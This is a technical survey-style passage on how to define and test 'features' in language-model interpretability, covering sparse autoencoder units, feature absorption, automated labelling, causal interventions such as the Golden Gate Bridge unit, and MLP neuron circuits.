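For example, suppose the data lie on a line, with a concept between 4 and 6 and everything else below 3 or above 7. The hull of the other data covers the concept, so no single unit can isolate it. But a unit that fires above 3.5 and another that fires below 6.5 fire together only on the concept. In a plane, isolating a cluster surrounded by a ring takes at least three units. No group of units can isolate the ring, because any half-space that contains the whole ring also contains whatever is inside it.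 A single unit can isolate any of the seven weekdays on a circle, because each is a corner of the polygon they form and one flat boundary can cut it off.

For each point outside the concept, the proof for groups finds a half-space that contains the concept but not that point. Finitely many of these half-spaces are enough to exclude all the data outside the concept, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed or guarantee that training will find them. It also doesn't limit TopK units. The fifth unit in the plus-sign example separates $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ from the point between them, which no group of ReLU units can do.

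Approximation is possible to any accuracy only if the concept is convex, apart from a negligible part. Even then it can need an enormous number of units. For a smooth convex concept of dimension $r$, the error shrinks with the size of the group as

$$\text{error} \approx A\,|M|^{-2/(r-1)}$$

where $A$ depends on the shape of the concept and the distribution of test points. In two dimensions, doubling the number of units cuts the error to a quarter. In 101 dimensions, halving it takes $2^{50}$ times as many units, about a million billion. For concepts that vary in many dimensions, this grade is out of reach in practice.

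Zhang and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of units an SAE needs to give every concept its own group of units. A million concepts need a million units if each group has one member, but only 182 if groups can have up to three. This minimum comes from counting combinations and does not account for whether the groups' regions would match any concepts.

### Clusters in a plane

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on clusters of two-dimensional points, each cluster representing one concept. One dataset had eight separate clusters, and the other had twelve that partly overlapped. For each concept, they ranked the units by how well each one matched it alone, then grouped the best few.

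Both types of SAE, ReLU and TopK, had single units with an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate. For a cluster that needed several boundaries, F1 rose from 0.41 with one ReLU unit to 0.85 with four, and from 0.46 with one TopK unit to 0.96 with three. A cluster that overlapped three others was harder to approximate, and the best ReLU group, which had five units, reached an F1 of only 0.63. One TopK result can't be right as reported, because it is for a group of five units in an SAE with $k = 4$, where at most four units can fire at once.

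Adding a unit to a group can also sharply lower its F1. Adding a fifth unit to the four that reached 0.85 lowered F1 to 0.09, because the new unit was inactive on most examples of the concept. Choosing units by total error instead of F1 caused a similar failure. One concept made up about an eighth of the data, so a group that missed nearly all of it had an error of only 0.125.

The experiments also show that "the unit for concept $C$" is ambiguous. The researchers picked the best group for a concept, then found the concept that best matched that group. At a width of four units, this was a different concept from the original 69% of the time. At 128 units the rate fell to 10%, but for TopK SAEs on overlapping clusters it stayed around 30%. Real concepts often overlap, so a search that starts from a concept may find a unit that fits another concept better.

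Zhang and colleagues combine units by intersection, which can raise precision but never recall. When individual units miss parts of a concept, their union can cover more of it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the union of all units whose precision for a concept exceeds a threshold and measures how much of the concept they cover together. The union can be less precise than any single unit in it, because the units tend to fire correctly on the same inputs while each adds its own false positives.

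### The "starts with S" unit that misses "short"

Some misses have a systematic cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose members nobody can dispute. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word. Then they looked in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the unit whose encoder vector was most similar to each probe.

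No SAE matched the probes. Units from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while units from SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. In one SAE for layer 3, unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. Yet it does not fire on "short", a word that both the probe and the model handle correctly. Unit 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

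The decoder direction of unit 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of that of unit 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as unit 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction. To see whether the model used this contribution, the researchers measured the difference between the score of the correct letter and the average score of the other 25. Ablating unit 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other unit had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

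They named this failure *feature absorption*. Their measure first finds the main unit or units for a letter. Some letters have more than one, such as separate units for capital and lowercase "L", and this ordinary splitting does not count. It then looks at words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main units are silent. Such a word counts as absorbed if the unit with the largest ablation effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

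$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. They think their measure understates the problem, since it misses cases where several units share the absorbed part or where the main unit still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a later token and ablating the word itself has little effect.

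### Why sparsity produces the gap

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty at no cost in reconstruction, as the earlier parent-and-child example showed, and Chanin and colleagues calculate by how much. Let $v_1$ be a parent direction ("starts with S") and $v_2$ a child direction ("short"), perpendicular and of length one, with the child never present without the parent. They consider SAEs with

$$e_1 = v_1 - \delta v_2, \quad e_2 = v_2, \quad d_1 = v_1, \quad d_2 = v_2 + \delta v_1$$

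where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On $v_1$ alone, only unit 1 fires, at 1. On $v_1 + v_2$, unit 1 fires at $1 - \delta$ and unit 2 at 1. The average L1 penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. This slightly overstates the gain, because $d_2$ becomes longer than one as $\delta$ grows. With its length fixed at one, the penalty at full absorption is 0.27, still less than 0.30. The proof covers only this family of SAEs, but in simulations with the same frequencies, the SAE learned the absorbed solution through training. When the researchers made the two components independent, the SAE recovered both correctly.

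Absorption also appeared in a simulated TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Silencing the parent unit frees its place among the $k$ active units for another.

Partial absorption shows why the threshold matters for set-based definitions. At $\delta = 0.8$, the parent unit still fires at 0.2 on child inputs, so it has perfect recall at a threshold of zero but misses every child input at a threshold of 0.3. In a simulation where the parent's amount varied, the parent unit fired at 0.22 on a typical input with both components, but did not fire when the parent's amount fell to 0.75.

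Later papers measure absorption in ways that are not interchangeable. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drops the ablation and counts full absorption when the main units are inactive and another unit supplies at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe. Such a measure can work at any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed part. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite, where an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears by a shared "fruit" direction and loses the separate fruits. With $k$ children active and child-specific parts of size $\alpha$, it calculates that the shared direction gives a lower loss once the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. A low absorption rate under one of these definitions is therefore not evidence of a low rate under the other.

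If a narrower concept should keep the units of a broader one, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add active units and remove none, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This can be tested without knowing what any unit represents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which units fired at the noun. In wide SAEs trained on artificial data, the original units had stayed active when another component was added. In language models, the set of active units changed far more than people would say the concept had. TopK SAEs cannot pass this test because $k$ is fixed, so each newly active unit must replace another.

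### Labels written by language models

The inputs that fit a unit's label form a third set, $L$. Scores for automated labels compare $L$ with the firing set $R_i$, and a high score means that the label predicts when the unit fires.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran SAEs on 10 million tokens, showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages on which a unit fired, and asked it for a label. At 2024 prices, this would have cost about $200 for a million units. A second model then used the label in several tests:

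| Score | What the scoring model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token |
| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage itself, which a good label should make easier if the unit fires there |
| Embedding | Turns the label and the passage into vectors and compares them |

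Simulation, the older method, is scored by the correlation between predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, since a unit is inactive on nearly all inputs. Differences between fuzzing and detection scores can be useful. For example, a label that names the right token but the wrong context may score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

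The label depends on which passages the labeling model is given. If it gets only those where the feature fires most strongly, it tends to write a precise label that misses the weaker firings. If it gets passages from the whole range, the label can become too vague to mean anything.

Vague labels can score well. Suppose a unit fires on 800 of 100,000 inputs, and its label fits those 800 and another 4,200. If the label is tested on 50 inputs where the unit fires and 50 random inputs where it doesn't, it will produce about two errors, for an accuracy of 98%. But the unit fires on only 16% of the inputs that fit the label. Zhang and Wang trace the complaint that this scoring favors recall back to 2024, and add that the scores hardly distinguish one SAE architecture from another. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that standard measures of interpretability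 don't correlate with one another.

One remedy is to choose harder silent inputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds inputs on which the unit is silent but a unit with a similar decoder direction fires. These inputs test whether the label distinguishes the unit from its neighbors, which random inputs rarely do. Another remedy, used in *SAEExplainer* (2026), is to have a model write new texts from the label and check whether the unit fires on them. A label that is too broad should fail this test. But when the unit stays silent, the result doesn't show whether the label or the unit is at fault.

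Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They show a language model 15 passages on which a unit fires and ask it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the unit fires. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million units, they found 1,347 units whose automated labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of 62 new passages that failed to activate a unit to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of new passages that did activate it. So the failures came mostly from the units, and occurred even in units with high label scores.

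Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 units to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tested. They had to exclude units that fired too rarely or needed longer passages, which removed 51% of units at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The averages therefore describe the more common and simpler units.

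These figures look much better than Anthropic's finding that its chosen units missed most relevant passages, but they come from an easier test. Tian and colleagues tested whether a unit fires on texts like those that already activate it, while Anthropic tested whether it fires wherever a concept occurs. A unit that responds reliably to a narrow part of brain science can score well on the first test and badly on the second. Tian and colleagues' test could also miss a gap such as the one at "short", because ten new passages with words that start with "S" may not include "short".

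### What firing sets leave out

Even a perfect match between $R_i$ and $C$ doesn't show what the unit does to the model. In a ReLU SAE, replacing $d_i$ with $-d_i$ leaves $R_i$ unchanged but reverses what the unit adds to the reconstruction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make this objection to labels in general. They argue that a list of contexts in which a unit fires is a correlation and can't show what would change if the unit were switched off.

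Some units are much easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple property of the input explains when it fires, and its detection score was only 0.6. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a unit that fires on "on" and certain verbs but mainly promotes phrases such as "based on". A label based on its firing set would make it sound like a preposition detector. In steering tests, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that labels based on a unit's effects predict the model's output better than labels based on its inputs, and that combining the two works best.

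A firing set may leave out more in some layers than in others. Liu and Deng compared each unit's encoder vector with the vectors that represent input tokens, and its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many units in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, and almost none matched a group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half matched a group of output tokens and hardly any matched input tokens. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose partly by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cutoffs. The firing set may be all that someone needs to detect a concept in a text, but it is least likely to be enough to explain what the model writes next in the late layers.

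## A feature as a cause of behaviour

Some researchers reserve the word "feature" for something that both tracks a concept and affects what the model does, because a unit could fire on every mention of a topic without affecting the rest of the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature for a concept $c$ as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors that meets two conditions. Its activation must predict whether $c$ is present, and it must be causally relevant to $c$, so that raising or suppressing it changes behavior associated with $c$. The structure can be a direction, a plane or a curve.

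Joshi and colleagues define a feature much more loosely, as any subspace of the space of activation vectors or of a re-expression of that space, such as an SAE's code. Every unit and every random direction therefore counts as a feature, and showing that a feature means anything requires separate evidence.

Under the survey's definition, an experiment can refute the claim that "unit 5 is a feature for coffee". Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, every unit is a feature, so an experiment can refute only the claim that unit 5 represents coffee. The researcher has to run the same experiments under either definition.

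The survey's definition sets no minimum for the causal effect, although a strong enough push along almost any direction changes the output somehow. It allows concepts that people have no words for, but the surrounding text describes features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, so it is unclear whether a structure that nobody understands counts as a feature. The survey also warns that a structure that meets the definition may be only one of several. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

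### Pairs of words that differ in one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) base their definition on pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", which differ in only one concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) split this definition into three claims: the differences between such pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept.

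At a model's last layer, simple algebra connects the three. Let $x$ be the activation vector there. Each possible next token $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and the model's score for the token is $x \cdot u_y$. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = x \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

Gender has a direction $g$ if, for every matched pair of masculine and feminine words, the feminine word's output vector minus the masculine word's is $\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is positive but can differ between pairs. If $x$ is the model's final activation vector, $x \cdot g$ measures how strongly the model's output favours the feminine word, so $g$ works as a probe. Adding a vector $v$ to $x$ changes the log-odds of the feminine word over the masculine one by $\alpha\, v \cdot g$, so any $v$ with $v \cdot g > 0$ works as an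 intervention.

The obvious choice, $v = g$, can have side effects. Suppose gender has the direction $g = (1, 0)$, the difference between English and French has the direction $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $\alpha$ is 1 for both. Adding $(1, 0)$ to $x$ raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 1, but also raises the log-odds of the French word by 0.6. Adding $(1, -0.75)$ instead still raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 1, but leaves the log-odds of the French word unchanged.

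Park and colleagues find such vectors with what they call a causal inner product:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top M b$$

They require a matrix $M$ that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The steering vector for gender is $Mg$, because $h \cdot Mg = 0$. In the example, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere gives the steering vector $(1, -0.75)$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step as a change of coordinates by an invertible matrix $A$, where $M = A^\top A$. In the new coordinates, the ordinary dot product replaces the one defined by $M$, and the model's predictions stay the same.

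The concept therefore has one vector for reading and another for steering, and $M$ converts the first into the second. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many choices of $M$ are consistent with a short list of concepts. Park and colleagues choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

Lee and colleagues reported that the pairs shared a direction in Llama 2 7B for gender, translation, plurals, capitals of countries and some other relations, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. They also reported that the directions for separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. This second finding is weak evidence, since later work showed that the directions for random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

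*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the definition covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. This excludes the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite to pair it with. The algebra also holds only at the last layer, where the model multiplies $x$ directly by the output vectors.

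Researchers can still subtract activation vectors at earlier layers, but with no guarantee about the result. Templeton and colleagues tried this at a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, for seven concepts that they could already steer with SAE units. For each concept, they averaged the activation vectors from one or two texts that contained it, subtracted the average from one or two texts that didn't, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the SAE unit for two concepts and failed for the other five. With so few texts, the difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two sets. Templeton and colleagues expect that larger sets might work as well as SAE units or better.

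### Estimand, intervention and equivalence class

Joshi and colleagues want every claim about a model's internals to specify three things, which they take from causal inference:

- The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question.
- The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the question is about.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

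The gender example has all three. The estimand could be the average change in the log-odds of feminine words over a set of prompts, and the interventions could be additions to $x$ at the last layer. If the researcher measures nothing else, the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(1, -0.75)$ and $(1, 5)$ belong to the same equivalence class, because each raises the log-odds by 1. The claim "this vector changes gender and nothing else" is false for two of them, but the researcher can't tell from this experiment which two. Measuring the effect on language as well would show that only $(1, -0.75)$ fits the claim.

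Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. The question is whether the experiments determine a unique cause, just as it was for atoms whether the data determine a unique dictionary.

### The Golden Gate Bridge unit at three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder": association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. The best-known SAE unit, unit 31164353 in Templeton and colleagues' widest SAE, illustrates how much the levels can differ.

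The 2024 study gives good evidence of an association: the unit fires on mentions of the bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated the firings of four units, including this one, and this unit's strong firings all fitted the description. Its weak firings also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues then took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Greek, Russian and Vietnamese, and this unit had the highest average activation of any unit in every language. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. These results don't measure how many mentions the unit misses. Anthropic later tested recall but found too few passages about the bridge to estimate it for this unit.

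**Intervention: raising the unit changes the output.** Templeton and colleagues split $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set the unit to a value $c$ in the reconstruction, and left the error alone. The result is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The researchers made this change at every token. When they set $c$ to ten times the highest value observed in the SAE's training data, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence for the label than more examples of the unit firing would be. The researchers had chosen the label from texts on which the unit fires, and the label correctly predicted the effect in a conversation where the unit would normally be inactive.

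But the study gives this result as an example and doesn't report how often it occurs across many prompts. The example shows that the intervention can have this effect, but claims at this level are usually about the average effect, which the study doesn't estimate.

The **counterfactual claim** is that, on this input, the output would have been different if the unit had been off. The clamping experiment can't support this claim, because where the unit is inactive, $f_i(x)$ is already zero and setting $c$ to zero changes nothing. The test has to set $c$ to zero on a text where the unit is active, such as a question about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report such tests for other units.

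"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Activation strength would have been a poor guide to them, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of switching it off was just 0.12. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California feature had little effect. The paper calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that strong evidence of association can reveal little about what a feature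 contributed to a particular answer.

Joshi and colleagues would hesitate to accept even these tests as counterfactual evidence. In Pearl's account, a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the unobserved circumstances behind what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that replacing activations performs only the second step. Their standard seems too strict for a claim about a single unit. Researchers can record a neural network's weights, its input and any random numbers used to pick tokens, so nothing about the run has to remain unobserved. Rerunning the network with those same values and one unit set to zero gives exactly what it would have computed if that unit had been zero.

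Caution is justified when claiming that a concept caused a model's behaviour. Switching off a unit for California doesn't show that the model's answer would have been different if it had not represented California, because other units may carry the same information. The reconstruction error, which the experiment leaves in place and which can amount to 35% of the variance, may also carry it.

Papers often use stronger language than their methods support, according to a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues. Language models compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about 53% of the claims could be read as a stronger type of claim than the method supports. A typical case is a paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a property. The figure depends heavily on the coding scheme, which treats "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims and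 ignores hedges such as "may". Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property. The seven models that classified the claims also showed only moderate agreement. The study measures how readers could misunderstand papers, and Joshi and colleagues say it is not evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

### How interventions mislead

Templeton and colleagues usually had to push units beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the highest observed value the model typically produced nonsense. An effect seen outside the normal range may not occur within it. Suppose a unit's activation $f_i(x)$ never exceeds 1 on real text, and a neuron in a later layer computes $\max(0, f_i(x) - 5)$. On real text the neuron always outputs 0, so the unit has no effect through it. If an experiment sets the activation to 10, the neuron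 outputs 5, and the unit has an effect through it that never occurs on real text.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a more favorable explanation. On real text, a unit usually fires together with several related ones, so an experiment that changes only one may need an extreme value to make up for the others. If so, the clamped unit behaves like a whole group, and the result is better evidence about the group than about the unit. Raising the related units together within their normal ranges would help distinguish the two explanations.

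Switching a component off can understate its effect because the rest of the model can compensate, so a small measured effect is weak evidence that the component does little. If a component adds 3 to a token's score and later layers restore 2 after its removal, the measured effect is 1. Hu and colleagues cite work on attention heads in which later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs.

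A large effect can also overstate how much a behaviour depends on a unit. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits downstream, which made singing seem more dependent on the region than it is. Removing a unit's contribution from $x$ is also a sudden change, and the later layers have not adapted to it.

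An intervention can also work as expected when the feature's label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues' unit labeled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff". If someone steers with this unit after "My favorite drink is" and gets "coffee", the label appears to be confirmed, but a unit for "coff" would produce the same result. A sentence about a funeral can separate the two hypotheses, because only a unit for "coff" should affect the word "coffin".

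Joshi and colleagues say that steering establishes a "control handle". For example, a vector that reliably makes a model more honest gives people a way to change its honesty. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the vector to represent honesty, since the vector may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally take. They suggest testing whether the effect carries over to other kinds of text, and whether it combines as expected with other parts of the computation.

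### Vehicle and content

Philosophers have terms for the difference between being able to use a feature to change a model's behaviour and having labelled that feature correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the system does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or a bridge. Researchers use "feature" for both, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a unit of an SAE or a property of texts.

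Changing a unit and observing the output tests the vehicle, because it shows that something in the model responds to this direction. To learn the content, or what the direction represents, the researcher needs inputs for which the possible contents predict different activations. The bridge unit might represent the bridge, the English phrase "Golden Gate", or landmarks in general. The unit also responds to pictures and to Greek text, which counts against the phrase. The same SAE has separate units for phrases with "Golden Gate" and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu, which makes the bridge itself the most plausible content. This evidence concerns when units fire, and the clamping experiment adds that the direction has an effect that fits the label.

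Interventions can help to determine content if researchers design them to separate the candidates. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who proposed criteria for choosing such interventions. One common method, iterative null space projection, repeatedly removes from $x$ the directions from which a probe can read a property. Harding argues that this method fails the criteria because it can't distinguish the intended content from other content that tends to accompany it.

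There is also no agreement on what determines a vehicle's content. It might depend on the inputs that activate the vehicle, the outputs it causes, the training examples, or its relations to other vehicles. For many units, these criteria give the same answer. But the unit that fires on "on" and promotes phrases such as "based on" represents a preposition if content depends on inputs, and something closer to "based on" if it depends on outputs. The survey's definition requires a structure to both predict the concept and affect its expression, so this unit is not a clear example of a feature for either concept.

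Hu and colleagues arrange the steps from a measurement to a mechanism into five principles, with a sixth, numbered zero, that applies to all of them. They mean researchers to return to the principles as evidence comes in, and a single study may address only some of them. For the bridge unit, the principles lead to these questions:

| Principle | Question about the bridge unit |
|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how one measures | Does the effect survive a different clamping value or a different SAE? |
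| 1. The choice of object is a hypothesis | Is one unit the right object, or a group of units or a subspace? |
| 2. Information in the model may go unused | Does switching the unit off change answers about the bridge? |
| 3. Causal relevance is not causal role | Does the unit identify the bridge, recall facts about it, or favor words related to it? |
| 4. Separate roles do not yet make a mechanism | Which earlier parts of the model activate the unit, and which later parts use it? |
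| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the finding hold for other seeds, prompts and models? |

The third principle goes beyond the survey's definition, which requires only causal relevance. Clamping the unit would make the model talk about the bridge under any of the three roles in the table. To tell the roles apart, a researcher has to say in advance which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, if the unit is used to recall facts, switching it off should damage answers about the bridge's length but not the model's ability to recognize the bridge's name.

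An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. Both halves of a brain region that prepares movements are active before the animal moves. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown. Similarly, if two units carry the same information, switching off either one might have no visible effect.

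### Whether success on a task is enough

Some researchers doubt that all this is necessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for choosing a measurable task that would advance an important goal if solved, and judging methods by their results on it. As Joshi and colleagues summarize the position, reconstruction error, sparsity and label scores reveal little about what a model has learned, so results on a well-chosen task are a better measure of progress. If clamping a unit reliably prevents a harmful answer, it may not matter exactly what the unit represents.

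Joshi and colleagues reply that this argument depends on the assumption it was meant to avoid. Success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if whatever produced the success also holds outside the test. Two explanations of the same success can make opposite predictions outside the test. For example, a unit that responds to "coff" passes any test made up of texts about coffee, but it also responds to "coffin". They point to probes built on SAE units that stopped working on new kinds of text, and to edits of a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question. In their view, stating the equivalence class in advance would show which assumption to check before relying on a method.

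Pragmatists could respond by testing on more varied texts, which Joshi and colleagues agree would partly solve the problem. But Joshi and colleagues also lack the evidence that would settle the dispute. They explain past failures convincingly but leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict new ones.

The two positions are closer if the required precision depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, because related concepts can share it without harm. Editing a single fact requires the individual components within that subspace. The clamping result for the bridge unit is enough for someone who wants a chatbot that talks about the bridge. But stopping a model from discussing the bridge requires knowing what remains when the unit is off, which the 2024 study doesn't report.

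## A feature as a neuron of the model itself

Many researchers would like causal tests to intervene on a basic part of the model's own computation. They define a feature as a computational primitive of the algorithm that the network implements. They usually compare a feature to a variable in a program's source code, which a programmer recovers by decompiling the machine code.

The comparison assumes that there is one program to recover. Somebody wrote the software's source code, but nobody wrote any for a trained network, and several programs may describe it equally well. This difficulty arises even in tiny networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers tried every possible input to one such network and concluded that its MLP multiplies sines and cosines of the two numbers. A later hypothesis was that the MLP multiplies by approximating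 two squares, since

$$\frac{(p+q)^2}{4} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{4} = pq$$

Further work found that the MLP instead approximates a trigonometric integral. These accounts largely match on the network's answers but involve different intermediate quantities, so each gives a different list of primitives.

A network that does a simple task can still be described in several ways. Suppose it sorts photographs of white and green mugs and plates into four kinds. We can describe it with two variables (color and shape), four separate cases, or a list of every photograph and its answer. All three descriptions match the network on those photographs. We might favor the two variables if the same change to $x$ switched the network's answer from white mug to green mug and from white plate to green plate. If the change worked only approximately, the number of primitives would depend on how much error we accept.

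If a feature is defined as one of the model's own neurons, researchers don't have to infer it from behavior, because the architecture specifies the neurons and the model computes a number for each one. These neurons already exist in the model, while those in Elhage and colleagues' definition might exist only in a larger network. Whether people can understand them is still an open question. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, but several studies from 2026 dispute this.

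### The gate, the input and the output vector

In most recent language models, each MLP neuron has three vectors. The gate vector $g_j$ and the input vector $u_j$ read the activation vector $x$, and the output vector $w_j$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron's value is

$$h_j(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

When $g_j \cdot x$ is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged and the gate is open. When it is negative, SiLU returns a small negative number, never below −0.28, and the gate is nearly closed. The MLP then adds up the results:

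$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, w_j$$

This sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with $h_j(x)$ in place of the unit activation and $w_j$ in place of the decoder direction. But the sum is exactly what the model computes, so there is no reconstruction error.

Unlike a ReLU unit, a gated neuron can take large values of either sign:

| Gate $g_j \cdot x$ | Input $u_j \cdot x$ | Value $h_j(x)$ |
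|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the neuron's value is 5.72, it adds a multiple of $w_j$, and when its value is −5.72, it adds the same multiple of $-w_j$. The texts that produce large positive values may be unrelated to those that produce large negative ones. Researchers therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, so a percentage of sides is not the same as a percentage of neurons. If 90% of sides had a single function and the two sides of each neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single function on each side, and those two functions could still differ.

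### About 200 neurons for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for one grammatical choice. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. In the test they set all other neurons to their average values and measured $M$, the average lead of the correct verb's logit over the wrong one's:

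$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{no neurons})}{M(\text{all neurons}) - M(\text{no neurons})}$$

If the lead is 4 with all neurons, 0.5 with none and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.94. The reverse test averages out the circuit and leaves the other neurons alone, which should eliminate the lead if the circuit is complete. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

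This matched the circuits built from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs, partly because they took the coordinates of the MLP's output as its "neurons". Those coordinates have no special role, because one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model. The values $h_j(x)$ can't be rotated like this, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Using these values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

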